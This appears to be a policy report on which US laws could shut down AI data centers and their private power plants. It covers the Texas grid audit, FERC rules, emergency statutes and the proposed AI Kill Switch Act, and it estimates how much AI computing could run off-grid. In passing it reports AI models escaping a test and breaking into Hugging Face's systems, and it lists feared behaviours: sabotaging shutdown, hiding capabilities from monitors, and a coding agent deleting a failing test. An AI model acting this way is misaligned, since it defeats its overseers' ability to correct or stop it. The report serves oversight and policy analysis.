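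Many data center developers also want their own gas plants. Baddour (2026), in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, reports that a handful of projects would emit over 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Latitude Media reports that Goodnight's turbines are expected to emit 4.5 million tons a year. At the same emissions per gigawatt, 100 million tons would come from about 21 GW of gas plants. Senate Bill 6 may have influenced some of these plans, but they would make sense without it.

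### The governor's audit

Texas tried to shorten the wait for grid connections in 2026. The PUCT approved a process in which ERCOT studies connection requests in groups and screens out speculative ones, according to San Saba News' *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*. The first round, called Batch Zero, began in June. The PUCT had already adopted its final co-location rule in the spring. It is unconfirmed whether the PUCT has also finished the general rule for connecting large customers, which covers fees, proof of land and disclosure of backup generators. The PUCT has until the end of 2026 to revise how customers pay for transmission lines.

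On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection and paused new connections until it was done. In his letter, Abbott complained that some companies had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use. Each project must now report its owners, funding, power supply, water needs and plans for working with the community. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that the state could deny grid access to projects that don't.

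ERCOT had already planned to audit some of these projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). In mid-August, its officials expected to check 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). A month later, the number of data centers to survey had grown to more than 400 (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

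The pause is hard to reconcile with White & Case's claim that the audit only collects information and puts no new burden on developers. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). One month's delay would cost a large campus far more in rent than any likely emergency shutdown, so the audit gives developers a better reason to leave the grid than the "kill switch" does.

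The pause may also have applied to data centers that left the grid. Rains (2026) reported on November 18, in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, that the state's environmental regulators had started reviewing data center permits again. VoltaGrid received its permit for the off-grid engines in Shackelford County the next day. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). That would be shortly before Abbott hands over to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on a pause of her own.

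## Who in the United States can order a private power plant or an AI system to stop

ERCOT can't disconnect a campus that has no wires to its grid, so officials who wanted to stop the engines in Shackelford County would have to use a different law. Congress has never passed a law for shutting down a private power plant because of what its customer's computers are doing. Officials can stop a plant or its fuel supply for other reasons, such as dangerous pollution, but the main federal authority over electricity is for ordering plants to run.

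| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | On or off | Does it reach a plant with no grid connection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary | War or an electricity emergency | On | On paper, but there are no wires to deliver the power |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Energy secretary, after a written directive from the president | An attack on the grid or a solar storm | Either | Usually not |
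| Natural Gas Policy Act | President | A severe gas shortage | Off, by sending the gas elsewhere | Yes, if it burns gas |
| Pipeline safety orders | Federal or state pipeline regulator | A dangerous pipeline | Off | Yes, if a pipeline feeds it |
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | EPA | Pollution that is an imminent danger | Off | Yes, if it pollutes the air |
| Defense Production Act | President | A national defense need | Mostly on | Yes |
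| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | A national emergency with a foreign source | Off | Only if a foreigner has an interest in it |
| State disaster laws | Governor | A declared disaster | Either | Yes |
| Fire codes | Local fire official | A fire or other immediate hazard | Off | Yes |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a reactor immediately, as it did at Peach Bottom.

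### Where FERC's authority ends

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission of electricity and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. The Federal Power Act leaves power plants mostly to the states and exempts power lines from FERC's authority if their owner consumes everything they carry. A developer that builds a plant beside its own data center and connects it to nothing else is therefore almost entirely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

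xAI's plant in Southaven could be an exception, because it sends electricity from Mississippi to computers in Tennessee. The Act normally treats that as interstate transmission. xAI could answer that it uses all the power itself, although the turbines belong to a subsidiary. Even if FERC won that argument, it would gain authority over the line and its terms of service, not a general power to shut down the turbines.

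FERC has been much more active where a data center shares a power plant's grid connection. In orders of December 2025 and June 2026, it told PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to write clear rules for "co-located load". Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*, explain that this means a customer whose wires join the plant's equipment on the plant's side of the grid connection. That customer must arrange one of three kinds of grid service:

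- Network service is the standard kind. A new interim version lets the data center start early, but PJM can interrupt it until the necessary grid upgrades are finished.
- Firm contract demand reserves a fixed amount of grid power for at least a year.
- Non-firm contract demand is cheaper and PJM can interrupt it. The customer may reserve as little as 0 MW.

A customer that takes limited service must install equipment that physically stops it from drawing more than its limit. FERC thought penalties alone might not be enough, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). If the customer ignores two instructions to cut its demand, PJM ends the limited service. PJM proposed to start offering the new services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

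These rules control only how much power a campus takes from the grid. FERC also accepted that a plant's owner can avoid them by ending its connection to PJM and serving the data center "fully islanded". The owner would give up backup power and sales to the grid, and PJM would have nothing to disconnect.

FERC's main concerns were reliability and cost. The Troutman Energy Report describes a concurring opinion in which Commissioner Chang worried that data centers taking little or no grid service could leave other customers paying for the network. On the day of the June order, FERC also told all six grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or change them, so the PJM model may spread. ERCOT is not one of them because most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction.

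### State exemptions for off-grid plants

In most states, a company that generates electricity only for itself is not a public utility. The law is more complicated when one company sells power to another, as VoltaGrid will in Shackelford County. In some states, such a sale could make the seller a utility, with regulated prices and a duty to serve, or violate the local utility's monopoly.

Several states removed that obstacle in 2025. New Hampshire exempted off-grid electricity suppliers. Utah let private suppliers serve new customers of at least 100 MW from closed systems, and Oklahoma made it easier for large customers to generate their own power from gas. West Virginia limited its utility commission's role in microgrid districts, where it also overrode local zoning. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a bill to exempt off-grid suppliers from most federal electricity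 regulation.

The exemptions probably take away less control than they seem to. Utility commissions mainly deal with prices, service territories and construction approvals, and they rarely have a quick way to stop a working plant. An exempt plant still needs an air permit and must follow the fire code. The state mostly loses the chance to set early conditions like those the Texas commission set at Goodnight.

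### Emergency orders under the Federal Power Act

The Energy Department can now issue orders under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act during a war, or in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity or fuel. The text in the U.S. Code allows orders for temporary connections and for the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", without notice or a hearing if necessary. All of these orders involve supplying electricity rather than stopping a generator.

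Data centers came under these orders during a winter storm in January 2026. At ERCOT's request, the Department of Energy let ERCOT direct backup generators at data centers and other large customers to run as a last resort (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). The order took effect the day the department signed it and lasted until January 27. It exempted generators that served critical needs, such as those at defense sites (Click2Houston, *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources*, 2026). Two days later, the department issued similar orders for PJM and the utility Duke Energy. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) notes that the orders could force data centers to burn diesel, putting grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules. Each order was meant to switch the computers to private power and keep them running.

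The department has also used section 202(c) since May 2025 to keep coal plants from retiring, including plants in Michigan, Indiana, Colorado and Washington State. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) describes the resulting lawsuits. S&P Global reports that appeals court judges pressed both sides in May 2026 on what counts as an emergency. Even a broad definition would only let the department order plants to run in more situations.

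These orders can reach private plants, because the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations apply section 202(c) to any "entity" that owns or operates generation, including a private corporation. This suggests an indirect way to stop some computers. If a campus could export power, the department could order its plant to deliver all its output to the grid, and the owner would have to switch off the computers to comply. An off-grid campus would first need a power line, which would take far too long to build in an emergency.

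Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, allows a wider range of orders. The president must first identify in writing a "grid security emergency," such as a cyberattack, physical attack or solar storm that threatens the grid's reliability. The energy secretary can then order any emergency measures needed to protect or restore that reliability, for 15 days at a time. The secretary could order a large customer to disconnect. No president appears to have used the section.

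Of the legal powers over electricity, section 215A fits an AI emergency best, because it might cover a cyberattack that an AI system carried out on the grid. However, the law covers "malicious" acts, and lawyers could argue about whether an AI acting without human instructions meets that test. Its orders also apply only to owners, users and operators of important parts of the national grid, or of equipment that supplies certain defense sites. An off-grid plant would normally be in neither group. If the government designated a data center as a critical defense site, a separate company that powered it might come under section 215A, but any order would still have to protect the electricity supply.

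### The gas supply

The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 lets the president decide who gets natural gas, but only after declaring an emergency because a severe shortage threatens homes and other high-priority users. An AI campus would probably have low priority, so it could lose its gas supply whether or not it had a grid connection. During the cold winter of 1977, Congress gave President Carter a temporary version of these powers, which federal officials used to move gas to regions that were running out.

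The federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration can order an operator to restrict or stop using a pipeline that endangers life, property or the environment, whether or not there is a shortage. If waiting would probably cause serious harm, the agency can give the order first and hold the hearing afterward. State regulators usually handle pipelines that stay within one state.

These orders can last a long time. In August 2021, a gas pipeline called Line 2000 exploded near Coolidge, Arizona, and killed two people. The agency required the operator to meet safety conditions before restarting the damaged section, and the line did not return to service until February 2023. A campus at the end of such a pipeline could run out of gas within about an hour, as Project Jupiter would, and have no power for months unless it found another supply. But the agency needs evidence that the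 pipe is dangerous, and a judge would probably overturn an order that used pipeline safety as a pretext for stopping an AI model.

### Section 303 of the Clean Air Act

Unlike the permit rules in the NAACP's lawsuit, section 303 is meant for pollution that is an "imminent and substantial endangerment", even if the polluter has a permit. The EPA can ask a federal judge to stop the emissions at once. If going to court would take too long, the agency can issue its own order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the agency sues within that time.

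The EPA first used its emergency powers in November 1971, when still air trapped smoke over Birmingham, Alabama. A federal judge signed an order in the middle of the night that made 23 companies cut or stop production until the air cleared. In May 2021, the agency ordered a refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, to stop operating after it sprayed oil droplets on nearby homes.

Section 303 could stop a gas-fired campus faster than most other laws, whether or not the plant is connected to the grid. It would be much harder to use against well-controlled engines in a remote part of Texas than against turbines near homes in Southaven, and it couldn't stop solar panels at all. The EPA also has to be willing to use it, and at Southaven the federal government has been defending the plant. The Energy Department could work against the EPA, because federal law protects a company from environmental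 penalties for what it has to do under a section 202(c) order. In January 2026 the department let PJM run certain plants regardless of environmental permits or state law, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Amid Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

### Defense and foreign threats

The Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. In January 2001, the Clinton administration used it to make gas suppliers keep selling to PG&E, a California utility close to bankruptcy. President Biden later relied on it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

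A president could in theory use the Act to take gas or computers from a private campus and give them to someone else. But the government would have to show how this served national defense, and the Act is poorly suited to a simple shutdown order. It might be more useful for keeping a campus running, since xAI already argues that the military needs Grok.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad power to freeze property and block transactions, but only in response to an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The property must also involve a foreign interest. Many AI projects would meet the property requirement. OpenAI's investors, for example, include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. The threat requirement is harder to meet, though an American model that foreign hackers had taken over would fit it much better than one that had malfunctioned by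 itself.

The president can sign a freezing order in a day. The pipeline company would then risk prosecution if it kept supplying a campus on the government's list, though the order itself wouldn't physically stop an engine. Courts can also act quickly to block the use of this law. In 2020, federal judges blocked President Trump's attempts to use it against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat before the main bans took effect.

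### Governors and fire officials

A governor may have the broadest power. The Texas Disaster Act covers severe damage, or an imminent threat of it, from natural or human causes, and its list of disasters includes a "cybersecurity event". After declaring a disaster, the governor can commandeer private property needed to deal with it, although the state may have to pay compensation. That property could include a private power plant, which the governor could then turn on or off.

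In 2020, many governors closed businesses within days because of COVID-19, but no governor appears to have used a disaster law to stop a data center. In Texas, Hinojosa is probably right that she can't ordinarily stop data centers that already have permits. A dangerous AI incident could give her stronger grounds, but the owner would almost certainly sue. State police would also need someone who knew how to shut down several hundred engines safely.

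Fire officials have much narrower powers but use them far more often. The International Fire Code, which many states and cities have adopted, lets a fire official have a building's utilities disconnected during an emergency or to remove an immediate hazard. The official should notify the owner beforehand if possible but doesn't need a judge's approval. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that cuts power to all equipment, including anything on battery backup.

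A building with several sources of power is harder to disconnect. When a data center owned by the French company OVHcloud burned in Strasbourg in March 2021, the site had no single switch for all its electricity, and it took almost three hours to cut the power. A private campus could have engines, diesel generators and large batteries, so firefighters would depend heavily on the owner's staff. Firefighters' authority also lasts only as long as the hazard, so a fire chief could lawfully shut down a burning data hall within minutes but could not shut down a safely operating one over a report about its AI model.

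### How the government stopped two AI models in June 2026

The fastest federal action against an AI system so far restricted who could use it and did not involve electricity. Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for every customer. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes the company's explanation that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

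The directive came from the Commerce Department, a US official told Bloomberg. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that its legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had regularly sent such letters about computer chips going to China, but this one was broader than any before it. The department withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

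Anthropic said the government's concern was a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep a model from helping with tasks such as hacking. It considered the method narrow and said it revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish its evidence. Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe models if the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

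For an official who wants to stop a model, this case is more encouraging than anything that happened at Southaven. After receiving a directive by letter, Anthropic withdrew two leading models from customers worldwide, while the data centers stayed on and its other models kept working. The directive worked because Anthropic obeyed it and still controlled its software. But it covered only access by foreigners, so it would be an awkward tool for stopping a model that was acting dangerously on its own.

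### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office also mentions the Anthropic directive and complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

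The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that includes one, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill exempts personal, academic and other noncommercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year.

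These tests would cover the largest AI companies but could miss a developer that kept a powerful model for its own use or was in its first year of sales. They would also exclude a company that only supplied electricity.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The bill doesn't specifically mention stopping a training run, although training is one of the main reasons companies build such large campuses.

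The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down;
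- people lose control of the system, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition of losing control is so broad that it could cover an AI coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear finished, even if nobody is harmed. The department's response would have to be proportionate, so such a case shouldn't lead to a full shutdown. The department also couldn't order a shutdown before an incident had happened, even if tests suggested that one was likely.

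The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately provoke bad behavior. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it might not cover the break-in that prompted it.

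After receiving an order, the company would have to save the model and its activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

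### If the developer refuses or can't comply

A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That may be too little, because renting out 1 GW of AI computing brings in $27 million to $33 million a day. A company that disobeyed to keep more than about 600 to 730 MW running could take in more than the fine, before costs.

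The bill's stronger remedy lets the attorney general ask a federal court to intervene. A company that ignored a judge's order could face much larger fines for contempt, and its executives could go to jail, which few large companies would risk to keep one model online.

The bill doesn't mention electricity, so a developer would have the same duties whether its computers ran on grid power or its own turbines. The power source would matter if the developer tried to shut down the model and failed, for example because the model had disabled the shutdown software. The bill treats that as a loss of control but provides no other way to stop the computers.

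At the Shackelford County site, an order to OpenAI would not bind VoltaGrid. If OpenAI asked for help, VoltaGrid and Oracle would very probably provide it, and someone could turn off the computers or their power by hand. If VoltaGrid and Oracle refused, the department would need a court order or one of the other emergency powers, none of which fits the situation well. If the site depended on the grid, officials could also contact its utility to have the power cut, though the computers might then switch to backup generators.

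### Status and objections

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses by then, but President Trump said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

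A different bill, from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in advanced models but let companies decide when to use it. Kentucky Republican Rand Paul blocked a quick Senate vote on it in September and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for checking prescriptions, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That objection is weaker against Lieu's bill, because few companies earn $500 million from a covered system. Senate negotiators were also working on a broader bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

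Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told NBC that AI systems can't yet seize computers and prevent people from shutting them down, and that he would rather require companies to monitor them. He may be right about today's systems, but companies have to build a shutdown mechanism before they need to use it. Monitoring is also of limited use if nobody can act on the results.

Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, expects some companies to object to the cost of a kill switch. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Bhargava says that a switch is not simple to build and that some existing technology lacks one. Anthropic's quick response in June suggests that cutting off customers is fairly easy when the developer runs the model itself, but it would be harder if the model were part of other companies' products. The German broadcaster DW raises the more serious concerns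 that the law would still rely on private companies to cooperate and that future models might learn to bypass the switch.

Foreign governments worry that Washington could switch off AI models their countries depend on. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch" after sudden restrictions on new models.

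### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Commission already has a somewhat similar power over models. Since August 2026, it has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, the same as the maximum penalty in Lieu's bill for 150 days of defiance. The EU's law doesn't cover the power plant either.

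Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers quickly make temporary regulations that requisition property or ban activities. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers could probably use them to shut down a private power plant in a grave enough emergency, but they made no such regulations even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

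China's cybersecurity law lets the government restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. State companies also run nearly all of the country's grid, so the government could cut off most data centers without going to court.

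## How much frontier AI computing could run without the public grid

A government that controls the grid, as China's does, can use that control to shut down only the computers that depend on grid power. In late 2026, private power plants in the United States could probably have kept about 3 GW of AI computers running without the grid. That is around 9% of the world's AI computing and perhaps a fifth of what the leading developers use. These are rough estimates because nobody publishes this total, and published counts of private power range from 2 GW in operation to 189 GW in development.

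### What to count

This section covers IT capacity that could run indefinitely with the grid disconnected, provided fuel kept arriving. A site that normally uses the grid counts if its own power plant could take over. A site with only emergency generators doesn't count, because these usually have only a day or two of fuel and permits that limit their running hours.

Most grid-supplied data centers could still get through that day or two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that backup generators are often large enough for a site's peak demand, but that some sites, including a growing number of the largest, have much less backup capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, one of the five largest AI data centers Epoch AI tracks, has 636 MW of IT capacity. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Microsoft trusted the local grid enough to leave out on-site generation and battery backup for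 its AI chips. If the grid failed, those chips would stop almost immediately.

### Why the counts disagree

BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of on-site gas generation running at data centers worldwide in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Thomas also counted about 2 GW, but in June and for the United States alone. xAI added hundreds of megawatts at Southaven between the two counts, so despite the similar totals, BloombergNEF had probably included plants that Thomas hadn't.

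The largest total comes from Martos (2026) at Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants. She counts 189 GW of US gas plants in development to supply data centers directly. Her count includes any plant built mainly for data centers, even those that may not be behind the customer's meter. The smallest total comes from Occam Edge, which tracked 12 projects, with 10.6 GW, that use on-site power as their main supply, Axios reported in July.

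The newest figures are 4.9 GW operating, 15.8 GW under construction and more than 115 GW planned, from Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). It summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, which took the first two figures from Cleanview. The headline's "off-grid" is too strong, since xAI's Colossus 1 and OpenAI's Abilene campus both have grid connections.

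| Source | What it counts | Operating | Under construction | Planned or in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, March 2026 | On-site gas, worldwide | 2 GW | 7.5 GW | 114 GW |
| Thomas, June 2026 | On-site generation, US | 2 GW | 1.1 GW | About 90 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | Gas plants built mainly for data centers, US | Not given | 16.9 GW | 189 GW |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | Computers on private power, US; equipment orders | About 3 GW of IT capacity by the end of 2026 | Not given | 75 GW of firm orders |
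| Newsroom America, November 2026 | On-site gas, US | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW | More than 115 GW |

In Cleanview's October 21 announcement, which gives only ratios, Thomas wrote that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Nearly double the June operating figure of 1,990 MW is a little under 4 GW, so 4.9 GW is believable if Cleanview found or confirmed another gigawatt over the next month.

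The construction figure is harder to explain, because four times 1,094 MW is only 4.4 GW. The June report used "under construction" in two ways. Its table included 1,094 MW of power plants, but its forecast included about 7.8 GW of plants at campuses where building work had started, even if no generator was visible yet. The 15.8 GW figure may use the second meaning, or Cleanview's new tracker may have changed the definition again. Martos's 16.9 GW suggests that the total is about right, although she included some plants that Cleanview would leave out.

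The growth in operating capacity surprised even Cleanview, which had expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. Some of the growth came from plants that few people had noticed. A gas plant at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, opened with almost no media attention, though Thomas describes it as one of the largest of its kind in operation. The June count could have missed other plants.

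### From generators to computers

Allowing for cooling and spare machines, the IT capacity that a plant can support is

plant capacity ÷ (spare capacity factor × facility factor).

The spare capacity factor is the plant's size divided by the site's total demand. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) gives estimates from the energy data company Enverus that range from 1.1 for engines and fuel cells to about 1.5 for large turbines. The International Energy Agency gives a higher range and warns that developers would have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than they need, according to Energy Central. The facility factor is the site's peak demand divided by its IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

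With Enverus's range, multiplying the two factors gives 1.32 to 2.1. The original plan for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County had 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computers, a ratio of 1.64. At that ratio, the 4.9 GW of plants now operating could support 3 GW of computers.

Holbrook and colleagues also give 3 GW, for the end of 2026. The two research firms therefore seem to describe mostly the same plants, with Cleanview measuring the generators and SemiAnalysis measuring the computers.

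A private plant often can't power its whole campus. Abilene has 824 MW of IT capacity, according to Epoch AI, but its 360 MW of turbines could run only about 220 MW of it. Colossus 2 has grown to 1,246 MW of IT capacity, which would need about 1,500 to 1,750 MW at full load. The trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven totaled 1,486 MW at the end of August, so on their own they would have fallen slightly short even with every turbine working. They could probably have met demand on an ordinary day, since Epoch AI says data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity.

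The 3 GW figure may also be slightly too high because some of the plants serve customers who don't run AI, and some may lack the controls to keep a steady frequency without the grid. No public count lists these plants separately.

### The share of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW. It estimates that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 79%. Dividing 15.7 GW by those percentages gives an estimated world total and its range, which the table compares with the capacity that could run on private power.

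| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site plants operating | 3.9 GW | 4.9 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Plant capacity per GW of computers | 2.1 GW | 1.64 GW | 1.32 GW |
| Computers that could run without the grid | 1.9 GW | 3.0 GW | 3.7 GW |
| All AI computers worldwide | 52 GW | 34 GW | 20 GW |
| Share | 4% | 9% | 19% |

The low column starts from Thomas's "nearly doubled" figure instead of 4.9 GW. The values in the outer columns are unlikely because every uncertain number would have to be wrong in the same direction.

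The middle estimate is probably too high. Epoch AI measures its list's coverage in computing, not power, and most of the listed sites opened since 2024. The newer chips at those sites do more work per watt, so the computers missing from the list probably account for a larger share of electricity use than of computing.

A separate estimate from chip sales gives a similar result. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW including cooling, which corresponds to about 23 GW of IT capacity. If that IT capacity doubled in 2026, the world total would be 46 GW and the private share would be 6.5%.

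Gartner's estimate is lower. Tom's Hardware reports that Gartner expects dedicated AI data centers in the United States to use 68 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of 7.8 GW. Epoch AI's 99 sites, most of them American, would average 12 to 16 GW. Gartner's figure covers the whole year, when many of these sites were still growing, and Gartner may define an AI data center more narrowly. If Gartner's figure is more accurate, private power has a larger share than the table suggests.

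The share is higher for the companies that build the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI together used the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million of these and disclosed that it used 1.9 GW. At the same power per chip, the five would have used 6.7 GW. If they doubled or tripled that in 2026, they now use 13 to 20 GW, and 3 GW of private power would be 15% to 22% of their total. The lower end is safer, because some of the private power serves other customers.

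### Company by company

The table gives generating capacity unless it says otherwise.

| Company | Operating | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Colossus 1 and 2, about 1.5 GW in mid-2026 | 1.2 GW of permanent turbines in Southaven |
| OpenAI | Abilene, 360 MW | Shackelford County (1.4 GW of IT capacity) and Project Jupiter (1.3 GW of IT capacity) |
| Meta | New Albany, Ohio, up to 400 MW if both plants opened on schedule | Bowling Green, Ohio, 350 MW; El Paso, 366 MW |
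| Anthropic | Rents computers from xAI | More than 1.5 GW at a campus in Texas; 300 to 500 MW of small gas engines |
| Google | Rents computers from xAI | Goodnight, 933 MW; Wyoming, 900 MW of fuel cells and more than 1 GW of turbines |
| Microsoft | None confirmed | 2.7 GW from Chevron in West Texas; 1.35 GW in West Virginia; 328 MW in New Jersey |

xAI is the only one of the six that clearly runs much of its computing on its own plants. Because Anthropic and Google rent some of that computing, disconnecting the grid would leave part of Claude's and Gemini's capacity running too.

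OpenAI has the largest privately powered campuses in development but little private power today. If its electricity use tripled in 2026 along with its planned spending on computing, the 220 MW that Abilene's turbines can support would be about 4% of its total. Shackelford County and Project Jupiter would add 2.7 GW of computing capacity, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

Thomas wrote in October that Anthropic had gone from an insignificant buyer of private gas power to one of the largest. For now, Anthropic's biggest known site is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1,037 MW of IT capacity and uses the grid. Amazon is also turning to private gas power. Fortune (2026) reports that it is developing an 8,000-acre site with its own gas plant in Pecos County, Texas.

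Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of private generation in 2026, but it also built its Fairwater Atlanta data center to depend completely on the grid.

### Forecasts

Haubert reports that Enverus expects private plants to serve 22.5 GW of the demand that US data centers add from 2026 to 2030, which is about 36% of an implied total of around 62 GW. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. If they do, the same plants would serve less than a quarter of that demand.

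At Enverus's ratio of generating capacity to demand, 22.5 GW of demand needs about 28 GW of generators. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity at the world's data centers by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. SemiAnalysis reports 75 GW of firm orders, far more than either forecast. It says it counts only binding orders for specific projects, but a project can fail after its owner has ordered the generators, and Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing market in turbines from failed projects. Some of the orders may also be for delivery after 2030.

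Several critics think the forecasts for off-grid power are too high. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that it is a "flimsy way to deploy AI" and that much of the capacity won't appear. Christian Okoye of Occam Edge uses the term "Dark Gigawatts", a reference to "dark fiber", the optical cable that telecom companies laid during the dotcom boom and then left unused.

The difficulty of getting financing is one reason to take the critics seriously. Lenders want a developer to have a tenant, tenants want a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer a schedule without money to reserve turbines or engines. Energy Central reported that Fermi America had neither a tenant nor a chief executive in April 2026. Martos found that more than half of the gas projects for data centers hadn't named the manufacturer of their equipment, and that nearly a quarter had no start year.

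Even a permit can be weak evidence that the planned capacity will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas received one in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. The developer of Nexus Hubbard, another Texas campus, has applied for a permit for 5,230 MW but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW.

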